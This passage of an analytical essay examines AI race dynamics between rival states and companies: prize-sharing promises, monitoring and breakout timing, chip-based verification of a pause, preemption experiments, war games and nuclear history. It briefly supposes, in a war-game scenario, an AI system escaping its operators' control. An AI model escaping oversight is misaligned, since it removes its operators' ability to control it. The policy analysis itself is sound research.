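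Bova and colleagues suggest a version of the clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody risks being bound alone. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. They are less confident about what happens after someone has won, and repeat the original proposal's warning that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

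This is a commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that such problems can cause wars between countries that both know a peaceful bargain would be better. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise to respect the bargain, but its rival knows that the stronger country will later be able to demand more. The rival may prefer to fight while it still can or, in an AI race, to deploy first.

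Suppose the winner of a prize of 100 has promised 44 to the loser. If the loser and its allies could do only 20 of damage if the winner broke this promise, the winner would hand over no more than 20. A rival that foresaw this would treat S as 0.2, which would lower the preemption threshold from 112.5 to about 21.

A promise to share the prize is therefore easiest to enforce when the loser least needs it. If Fearon is right, the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can still bargain, but it also has less to fear from losing. The loser needs the promise badly if the winner gains a decisive advantage, but then it has no way to enforce it.

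The two sides could reduce the problem by handing over the money before anyone wins. Each might leave a deposit with a third country, which would give the first deployer's deposit to the other side. A deposit of 11 would make going first and going second equally good when the prize is 40, and a deposit of 27 would do the same when the prize is 80. The third country would need to be able to withhold the money from a winner with AGI, and the loser would need to be free to spend it.

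Rival companies could share the prize more easily than rival countries. A government that remained stronger than the winning company could tax it or enforce its pledge to share, but two rival governments have no such authority above them. Money may also be inadequate compensation for a country that fears losing its independence. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize like profits, but such a country might not accept 44 per cent of the proceeds.

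## Whether watching a rival prevents a breakout or provokes one

Rival governments would also have to check for themselves whether the other side was keeping to a stand-down. Tan expects that reliable checks, through monitoring built into chips and audits by outsiders, would calm the race at first but set off a sprint near the end.

While the rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can see that it has time. In the earlier example (π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0), it no longer has to deploy as soon as the prize passes 12.5 for fear of coming second. It can hold off unless the prize exceeds 62.5, the point above which deploying is worthwhile in itself. This protects the other side less, because if the prize is 80, a leader that knows it has no competition can still expect to gain 14 by deploying, while the other side can expect to lose 40.

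The laggard can see when the leader is close to deploying. Tan expects the laggard to respond by deploying an unready system in self-defence, which is breakout instability.

### When a laggard gains by dashing

Tan does not calculate when such a dash would be worthwhile, but his payoffs are enough to work it out. Suppose the prize is worth 40 and the leader's system has a 0.8 chance of being aligned. A laggard that waits has an expected payoff of −40. If its own unready system has a chance p of being aligned, dashing has an expected payoff of 40p − 200(1 − p) − 10, which is better than −40 only if p is above 0.71.

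The laggard's saviour premium is negative here, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe would deter it. If D were 2,000, p would have to be above 0.79.

A laggard whose system has only an even chance of working should therefore wait, since it expects −90 from dashing. It might dash anyway if it overrated its own work; if it believed its chance was 0.75, it would expect −30. It might also dash because it couldn't bear the rival's victory. If it would lose a further 50 from domination by a successful rival, waiting is worth −80, and the chance of success needed to justify a dash falls from 0.71 to 0.54. To justify a dash at even odds, the loss from domination would have to exceed 62.5, which is over one and a half times what AGI is worth in the example.

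The laggard needs a slightly lower chance, 0.65, at the point Tan has in mind, when the prize passes 62.5 and the leader can deploy at a profit. If the laggard would also lose the extra 50 under domination, the chance it needs falls to just under 0.5.

A laggard that is close behind can dash without hatred or overconfidence. At the speed of learning used earlier (λ = 0.2 a year), a laggard less than about 1.9 years behind a leader at 0.8 is above 0.71. The leads analysts measured in 2026 were three to seven months. If the laggard had done comparable safety work, seeing the leader get ready could be enough to set off a dash. The laggard might not need an unusual appetite for risk either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' general attitude to risk did not explain their unsafe choices, although they made fewer of them when the risk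 to themselves was high.

Whether monitoring makes things worse depends on what the laggard would have done without it. Suppose a laggard puts its own chance at 0.75 and so expects −30 from dashing. Without monitoring, it thinks there is an even chance that the rival is about to deploy, and that otherwise nobody will.

| What the laggard knows | If coming second is worth −40 | If coming second is worth −80 |
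|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond even odds | Waits | Dashes |
| The rival is about to deploy | Dashes | Dashes |
| The rival is far from deploying | Waits | Waits |

Monitoring can provoke a laggard into dashing only if it was calm enough to wait when it knew nothing. A more frightened laggard would have dashed on a guess, so monitoring can only calm it. Inspections are therefore most likely to restrain a government that already assumes the worst about its rival.

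The leader is also watching, and if it sees a laggard preparing to deploy a system with an even chance of working, it expects a payoff of −100 from letting this happen and −18 from deploying its own system first. Monitoring in both directions could therefore replace a breakout by the laggard with a less dangerous one by the leader.

Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, promising the laggard a fifth of the prize raises its bar for dashing from 0.71 to 0.76. A share of 4/9, which closed the suicide region earlier, raises the bar to 0.83, so the laggard would dash only if it thought its own system was safer than the leader's.

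### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race and found that rivals sometimes take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to that model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that this knowledge can also make a race safer.

Two states each have a research capability, and each chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The remainder is the state's performance, k. State 1 wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), whereas in the older model the better performer always wins. The outcome is mostly luck when m, the "decisiveness" of the race, is low, but a small advantage almost decides the winner when m is high, which tempts states to give up less capability for safety.

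The table shows the risk of disaster when both states know both capabilities. The figures come from solving the model's equations with enmity at 0.9, close to its maximum.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Risk if the states are level | Risk if one is 0.5 more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 53% |

In the two more decisive races, discovering a gap reduces the danger, while discovering a tie increases it. When m is 2, by contrast, two tied states take no risks, but a state that knows it is behind takes a few.

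If each state knows only its own capability, the danger again comes from weak states, which take risks even if their rivals are just as weak. In the paper's main example, this secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, was real and public. It showed the Americans that they were close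 behind, and they launched their own satellite about four months later.

They suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after it knew it was ahead.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests a race grows more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans were working in secret and could forecast roughly when they would finish. If AI follows the same course, openness will help early on and become dangerous late. Tan expects the same, for a different reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against believing hype about AI, since experts then thought human-level systems were decades away.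 But OpenAI hopes to automate AI research by 2028, so the race may already be nearer its decisive stage than Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed.

In this model each state chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does, but under an agreement states watch each other so that they can respond.

### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

A stand-down can survive cheating if detection and response together take less time than breakout. Suppose a secret project would need six months to reach a decisive capability. If the other side takes two months to notice the project, one to confirm it and two to stop it, it will be stopped a month before it succeeds. A project that needed only four months would succeed before the other side could stop it.

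The response has to stop the project. A government that only restarts its own programme will also need six months, and it will start three months behind. Cutting off the supply of new chips would not affect the chips the cheating side already has. If the breakout time is short, the remaining options are pressure that works immediately or sabotage.

Inspectors may also miss a breakout by chance. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project each month, and stopping it takes two months, a six-month breakout leaves them four months to look and a 76 per cent chance of finding it in time. A three-month breakout leaves them one month and a 30 per cent chance. Suppose the prize is 80, so that an undetected breakout gains 14. The penalty for being caught would then have to be about 4.4 to deter the six-month breakout and about 33 to deter the three-month one.

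Slow detection can keep rivals from stopping together even if neither intends to cheat. In another version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster because its rival is still racing. If the average delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If the average delay is short enough, both always stop eventually, but they overshoot because each would rather stop second. The upper bound on the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

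Somewhat faster detection can also backfire when the firms only partly trust each other. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out, so it may no longer stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster.

AI companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them, which further delays any reaction from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that a longer delay makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. An agreement that covered only released models would not remove this delay.

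Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around breakout time, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time* (2026), a blog post written before the September summit between the American and Chinese presidents, proposes a target of two to three years for AI, arguing that estimates for AI are much less certain. If an agreement aims for three years and the true figure is one, governments still have time to act, but they may not if it aims for one year and the true figure is four months.

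Meeting that target would require more than freezing AI at today's level. The post's author believes that, at the current pace, AI could be fully improving itself within one or two years, which is less than the proposed breakout time. AI also speeds up its own development, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than the fifth before it. The author therefore suggests destroying the most capable existing models or limiting how many chips anyone can hold. Neither measure would remove the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

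### A treaty broken in secret

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which the treaty banned. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Some of the work took place in closed cities. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that these cities were left off most maps and that even ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter them.

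In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The outbreak was a very strong clue that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty, and American officials suspected it had. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, 13 years after the outbreak. By the detection-time rule, the treaty had failed long before that admission.

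The Soviet case is good evidence that a large state can hide a forbidden programme. But we can't learn much from it about what happens when a secret breakout is decisive, because the Soviet Union could not use the programme to dominate anyone while its rivals still had nuclear weapons.

The Soviet case also suggests that a promise does little to reassure a rival if nobody can check it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, yet Soviet biologists later said that the possibility of the Americans catching up was one reason they put performance ahead of safety. Inspections in both countries might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of the excuses for it.

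### What inspectors could see

The Soviet laboratories were hard to judge from outside partly because research on vaccines and research on weapons can look alike. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI has the same problem in a worse form. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of the pair's 2023 paper, how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and a close look at a technology that is used everywhere reveals many unrelated secrets.

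Nuclear technology needs distinctive plants and has a narrow range of uses. AI is harder to distinguish and more widely used, and Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring watermarks or separate hardware, instead of trying to control AI itself. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts.

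This could help with autonomous weapons, but it would do little to prevent the breakout considered here, because a company could build AGI in an ordinary commercial data centre without labelling it military until it was finished.

Most proposals for verifying a pause count chips and avoid the question of military use. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a typical plan, in which governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models as long as these were not catastrophically dangerous. If they were, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, even on quite small groups of chips.

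New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

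Existing chips are a bigger problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. A frontier training run uses thousands of times as many. Inspectors could hardly miss a site that large, but a group of chips just over the treaty's limit could fit in an ordinary server room.

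### Replacing the training chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

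Inspections speed up detection, whereas this plan slows breakout, because a government that decided to cheat, or to leave the agreement openly, would first have to obtain training chips again. The delay would also weaken Tan's endgame sprint, since each side could see that the other was years from deploying anything new.

Fithian argues that cheating on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide. OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI does. Chips are also expensive enough to leave long paper trails, and American businesses report such purchases to the tax authorities to claim deductions. These records are good evidence against a company that hides chips from its own government, but they would be much less useful if the government itself were cheating, as in the Soviet case.

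The plan needs inference-only chips, which do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It says customers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to deliberately make future ones bad at training. Until factories had produced enough of the new chips, the pause would depend on finding and monitoring the old ones.

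The plan assumes only that the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other has, not that they trust each other. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Better algorithms let a cheat train the same model with fewer chips or in less time.

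Training Astra took roughly 500,000 chip-months, if 100,000 chips ran for five months. Suppose a decisive system would need ten times as much, and a cheat secretly trains on 100,000 chips that it claims to use for inference. Its breakout time would be 50 months. If detection and response take five months, as in the earlier example, the stand-down is safe by a wide margin. But each doubling in efficiency halves the breakout time. If efficiency doubled every year, then after about three years and four months, breakout would take less than five months. For the stand-down to stay safe for ten years, efficiency could double no more than once every three years.

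The same progress slows detection. Once training is ten times as efficient, a cheat willing to wait the original 50 months needs only 10,000 chips, which are easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if a dangerous system needs less computing power, a secret chip factory can be smaller and simpler, and eventually becomes feasible.

For this reason, *The Closing Window* would restrict research on algorithms as well as training, though research is much harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheater who develops better methods on a small hidden cluster and then uses them for a large training run on monitored chips. Inspectors might catch the second step by reviewing the training data and methods, but they could not if the training also took place in a secret data centre.

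AI models that can do research make the problem harder still, because running them takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could scan the models' prompts and answers, but this would work only if they covered nearly every relevant cluster. Scanning would also expose the business and military secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to protect.

*AI breakout time* proposes adjusting the limits when research leaks anyway. If someone published a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the body running the pause could order the destruction of the most capable permitted model or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. Each government would then have to give up something valuable because of a breach it might not have committed, just after its own breakout time had shortened.

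## How often people and states strike first when it seems to pay

In the models, people notice when they would gain by moving first, and they act on it. Economists and psychologists have tested in laboratories whether real people do this, mostly with students playing for small sums. There is less evidence on governments, because few states have had a strong reason to strike first, so analysts also rely on war games and a few historical cases.

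### Racing for an investment

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010) is the closest laboratory test of an economic preemption race. Its subjects were 72 undergraduates in California. In each round, they watched the value of an investment start at 50 points and move up and down at random, with a tendency to rise. The first to invest received its current value minus a private cost of between 50 and 80 points, and the others received nothing. The investment could also vanish at any moment, so waiting was risky even without rivals.

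Subjects played some rounds alone and others in groups of three. The investment lasted an average of 29 seconds in some sessions and 67 seconds in others. The predictions in the table come from the paper's formulas, applied to a subject with the average cost of 65.

| Value at which subjects invest | Alone, predicted | Alone, actual median | Two rivals, predicted | Two rivals, actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
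| Investment lasts 29 seconds | 98 | about 80 | just under 70 | 66 or 67 |
| Investment lasts 67 seconds | 117 | about 87 | just under 70 | 66 or 67 |

Rivalry made people invest much earlier, as the theory predicts. It also made them ignore how much they might gain by waiting. People on their own held out for more when the investment was likely to last, but people with rivals did not. If AI developers behave like this, evidence that another year of work would greatly improve a system may not persuade them to wait.

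The subject with the lowest cost moved first about 80 per cent of the time, and the one with the highest cost did so less than 5 per cent of the time.

People also invested earlier than the theory predicted in two respects. Those playing alone mostly invested well before the best moment, even though no rival could invest first. Those with rivals got hastier with practice. At first they held out for a profit of 7 or 8 points, close to the 7.5 that would have earned the most against the way other subjects actually played. By the last of the 25 competitive rounds, their target had fallen to about 4.4 points in one version and 2.7 in the other, according to the fitted trend.

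The software did not let subjects invest at a loss, so the experiment cannot show whether people would enter Tan's suicide region. Subjects whose rivals succeeded also missed out on the profit but suffered no other harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about companies competing for a market than about states afraid of being dominated.

Subjects did not learn when their rivals had tried to invest until the round was over, whereas AI companies see each other's releases immediately. *Clock games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2010) found that visible moves can set off a rush. Each player received a private signal at a random time and then chose how long to delay. The results broadly matched the paper's theory, in which players delay less when their signals arrive closer together, and all follow immediately when they see someone move. Such a rush might explain the cluster of AI releases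 in November 2025 better than Qi's model does.

### Attacking out of fear

Companies race for profit, but a state may also strike just to be safe. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) isolates this motive in a game. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on, and can no longer strike back, so the attacker gains protection but no money.

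By Schelling's calculation, when attacking costs little, an attacker ends up almost as well off as in peace, so even a small chance that the other player is hostile can justify an attack. This makes Abbink and de Haan's game a hard test of restraint. They ran four versions to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite among players, but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

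In Schelling's terms, the chance of an unprovoked attack was close to zero, but the players did not know that and seem to have greatly overestimated it.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, found much the same in a simpler game, where attacking costs the attacker a little money and the victim a lot more. A significant proportion of participants attacked someone who could attack them, although neither side had any incentive to start.

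In the thesis *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls staying passive clearly the more profitable choice. That is true only for a player who is fairly sure that the other will stay passive too. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker loses 1 and the victim loses 10. A player should then attack if the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent. If more than one player in ten attacks out of fear, the fear is justified. Two people with no quarrel are then in an assurance game, where both do best if neither attacks, but they may well fail to reach that outcome.

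A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that players in this game attack out of fear, not spite. Whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group made no difference. But the groups were artificial and had no history, so the result is weak evidence about two countries with a long list of grievances.

Frightened people do not always attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) had groups face each other and found that participants felt intense fear of the threat from the other group but were no more inclined to strike. This is a little encouraging, since governments and companies also decide in groups.

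Another experiment comes closer to the commitment problem. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power made an offer to a declining one, which could accept it or fight. A second round repeated this after the odds in a fight had moved towards the rising power.

A numerical example shows why a declining power might fight early. Suppose two powers have 100 to divide at each of two stages, the winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A declining power with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 from an early war. If its chance will fall to 40 per cent by the second stage, it can expect an offer of 30 then, so an offer of 80 now is enough to prevent a war. If its chance will fall to 10 per cent, it can expect nothing later, so even an offer of the whole first 100 would not prevent a war.

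The students behaved roughly as this logic suggests. They fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself to a later offer. They also fought fewer when they could talk to each other and when the game was repeated. In an AI race, the expected shift in power is huge and binding promises are hard to make, and the students fought most under those conditions.

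None of these experiments gives a rate that anyone could apply to governments. A student who deactivates a stranger loses no allies and kills nobody. Governments have advisers, more time and much more to lose, which should make them slower to strike. But the experiments do show that fear alone, without greed or malice, can be enough to make people strike first.

### What players do in AI war games

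War games put people in a position more like a government's. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about rival AI developers and their governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The paper reports that races were repeatedly destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

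All forty-three games shared a design and a view of how AI might develop, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the rules make a lead decisive, players will treat it as decisive. A game also compresses years of rivalry into four or five hours, which leaves little time for the slow work of building an inspection system. Players also face no real-world consequences for bombing a data centre.

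RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND had only begun playing it by April 2026 and presents what it has learned as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game cannot yet support any claim about how often a real government would attack.

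RAND has much more experience with its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants advise an American president during a crisis. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players.

One of the scenarios, Cyber Surprise, closely resembles a breakout. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions held in 2025, some with former senior security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair flaws in software. The United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks as China patches them. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and the evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Beijing is responsible.

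Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use what access remained before losing it. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They wanted this even though they lacked good intelligence about what the system could do, or even about how far comparable American models had advanced. The AI might also have escaped its operators' control, in which case Beijing might not have ordered the attacks.

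The players in the exercise attacked early on poor information, which is the behaviour that worries critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But the scenario encouraged this, because American access was shrinking by the hour and waiting had an obvious downside. The players also couldn't negotiate with a real Chinese government. The exercise is better evidence that officials could think this way than that they would act on it.

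Games with Chinese participants can at least show how each side interprets the other's actions. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A pause in AI development could be misread in the same way. If a company stopped releasing models, its rivals could not tell from that alone whether it was keeping its promise or hiding its best work.

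### How few wars begin this way

States seem to strike first far less often than players in the games do. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three of them preemptive, meaning that the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. The three were the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter found other motives in these three wars too.

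Israel's case is probably the easiest to recognise from Schelling's model. In May 1967 Egypt sent its army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Both air forces were vulnerable on the ground, so whichever side struck first would gain a great deal. Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning of the war.

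Bargaining theory gives one reason such wars are rare. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If striking first gives no advantage, each expects 40 from war, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 40. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, each could expect 45 from attacking, which still leaves room for a deal. If it raises the chance to 65 per cent, each could expect 55, and no division gives both that much.

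Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on this theory, concludes that the advantage of striking first is rarely large enough to outweigh the losses from war. A smaller advantage can still contribute to a war that has other causes, because it narrows the range of possible deals.

Reiter's count is reassuring about AI only if AI is similar in this respect. People who fear a breakout think that whoever moves first could be almost certain to win. At a 90 per cent chance of winning, each state in the example would expect 80 from moving first, so no deal could satisfy both unless the costs were also much higher. In most of the disputes behind Reiter's 67 wars, moving first offered a much smaller advantage.

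The count also leaves out the occasions when a government was tempted to strike first but held back. Three of the 67 wars were preemptive, but the question for AI is how often states strike when striking first seems advantageous. If there were only ten such occasions in those 165 years, states struck in nearly a third of them, but if there were 300, they struck in 1 per cent. Nobody has a good list of the occasions when governments held back, and some did so because the other side saw the danger and made concessions.

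Even a low rate of preemption may not be reassuring. One of Reiter's three preemptive wars killed millions of people, and a single premature deployment could cause the catastrophe described in models of AI races.

### Why the United States did not use its atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually, and some Americans argued for a preventive war before it did. If, as Burdette and Demelash argue, a monopolist is the likelier attacker, this was probably a dangerous period. The United States never attacked, and *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the idea never received serious consideration. It gives several possible reasons and identifies a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important.

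American leaders also had less to gain from an attack than their nuclear monopoly suggests. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, according to declassified figures published by the historian David Alan Rosenberg. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers estimated that a planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people, but that the Soviet Union would not surrender and its army could still overrun Western Europe.

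So the US nuclear monopoly was a large technical lead without a decisive advantage. This fits the rule that an attack is worth making only if it prevents a bigger loss than it causes. But we can't infer from it what Washington would have done with a weapon that could have disarmed the Soviet Union with little loss to the United States and without killing millions. Some people expect superintelligence to provide roughly that ability. Moral aversion to attacking might well be weaker if the attack were carried out by software.

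American leaders also thought they had time. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later, almost four years ahead of that estimate. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and spies inside the American project had supplied the design. A leading state that feels safe enough to wait is less likely to attack, but it may be wrong about how long its lead will last.

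### Building the bomb after Germany had dropped out

The Manhattan Project began as a preemptive race against Germany. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not build one in time to affect the war. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when the American intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

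The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

In Tan's model, a leader that learns it has no rival can hold off unless the prize is above the survival threshold. The prize was probably above that threshold for the American government, because a bomb might end the war with Japan and would strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union afterwards.

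Most of the money had also been spent by then. In the earlier example based on Tan's model, the survival threshold is 62.5 when deploying costs 10. If the leader has already spent 9 of the 10, the threshold falls to about 51, because only 1 is left to pay. So even if nobody would start a project without a rival, it may still be worth finishing when there isn't one.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer in the race to build an atomic bomb. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

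This isn't a clean test, since the United States was still at war and had an immediate use for the weapon. But it suggests that learning a rival is behind may not end a race. If American companies learned tomorrow that China was years behind, their investors, data centres and curiosity would still give them reasons to continue.

### Iran and the fear of a short breakout

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its main sites. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon within a year, or even a few months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran, and a short breakout time was again among the stated reasons.

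There was good evidence of what Iran could do, but much less that it had decided to build a nuclear bomb. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. If enriched further, this would have been enough for nine or ten bombs. But in March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a bomb.

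These attacks were preventive, not preemptive, because nobody claimed that Iran was about to launch a nuclear strike. They fit Burdette and Demelash's account quite well, since both attackers already had nuclear weapons (though Israel has never admitted it) and wanted to stop a weaker enemy from getting them. They also fit the earlier calculation, in which a government that dreads defeat attacks on slight evidence of a dash. Israeli leaders have long called an Iranian bomb a threat to their country's existence, so even a small chance of one could seem enough to justify a war.

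The attacks did not quickly settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm had already wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to enrich far more uranium than before. After the bombing in June 2025, Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the damaged sites, so they could no longer check where the enriched uranium was. The attackers had reduced Iran's ability to make a bomb but knew less about what remained, and eight months later they were at war again. Sabotage of AI projects could easily follow this pattern, because stolen or copied model weights are much easier to hide than uranium.

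Other governments may also have concluded from Iran's choices that the most dangerous place to stop is just short of a bomb. Iran stayed close enough to a bomb to frighten its enemies but had none to deter them. North Korea built nuclear weapons and has not been invaded.

However, Iran's case does not show that a short breakout time usually leads to an attack. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and the skill to build a bomb fairly quickly, but nobody has bombed it for that. Its neighbours and allies mostly don't expect it to try. Decades of hostility made Iran's breakout time so alarming, and the attackers also knew that Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China are also hostile to each other, but each could destroy much of the other in retaliation, which gives both a far stronger reason to hold back than Iran's enemies had.

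## Who stops first: unilateral, conditional and joint pauses

Two rivals that both want to stop still have to settle who stops first. The first to stop may lose ground while its rival decides whether to follow, and the rival has to guess whether the pause is genuine.

### Four ways to begin

A company can stop alone and stay stopped whatever its rivals do. A more cautious company might stop alone but start again if nobody joined it, or promise to stop once the others had. The rivals can also negotiate an agreement to all stop on the same day.

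The RAND model gives a rough idea of the risks for two companies that are already racing. With the earlier illustrative figures (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 20), each company expects 40 if both keep racing, 60 if both stop, and 24 if it stops while its rival carries on. "Stopping" here means returning to the careful pace. Suppose also that a company loses a tenth as much from a temporary pause as from a permanent one.

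| First step | Payoff if the rival carries on | Payoff if the rival stops too | Worthwhile if the chance of the rival stopping is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 24 | 60 | 44% |
| Stop, but resume if the rival carries on | 38.4 | 60 | 7% |
| Promise to stop if the rival does | 40 | 60 | 0% |

The earlier calculation used the same figures but required 80 per cent confidence in the rival, because each side chose without seeing the other's choice. Here the rival can see the pause and respond to it, and without a pause the race is sure to continue.

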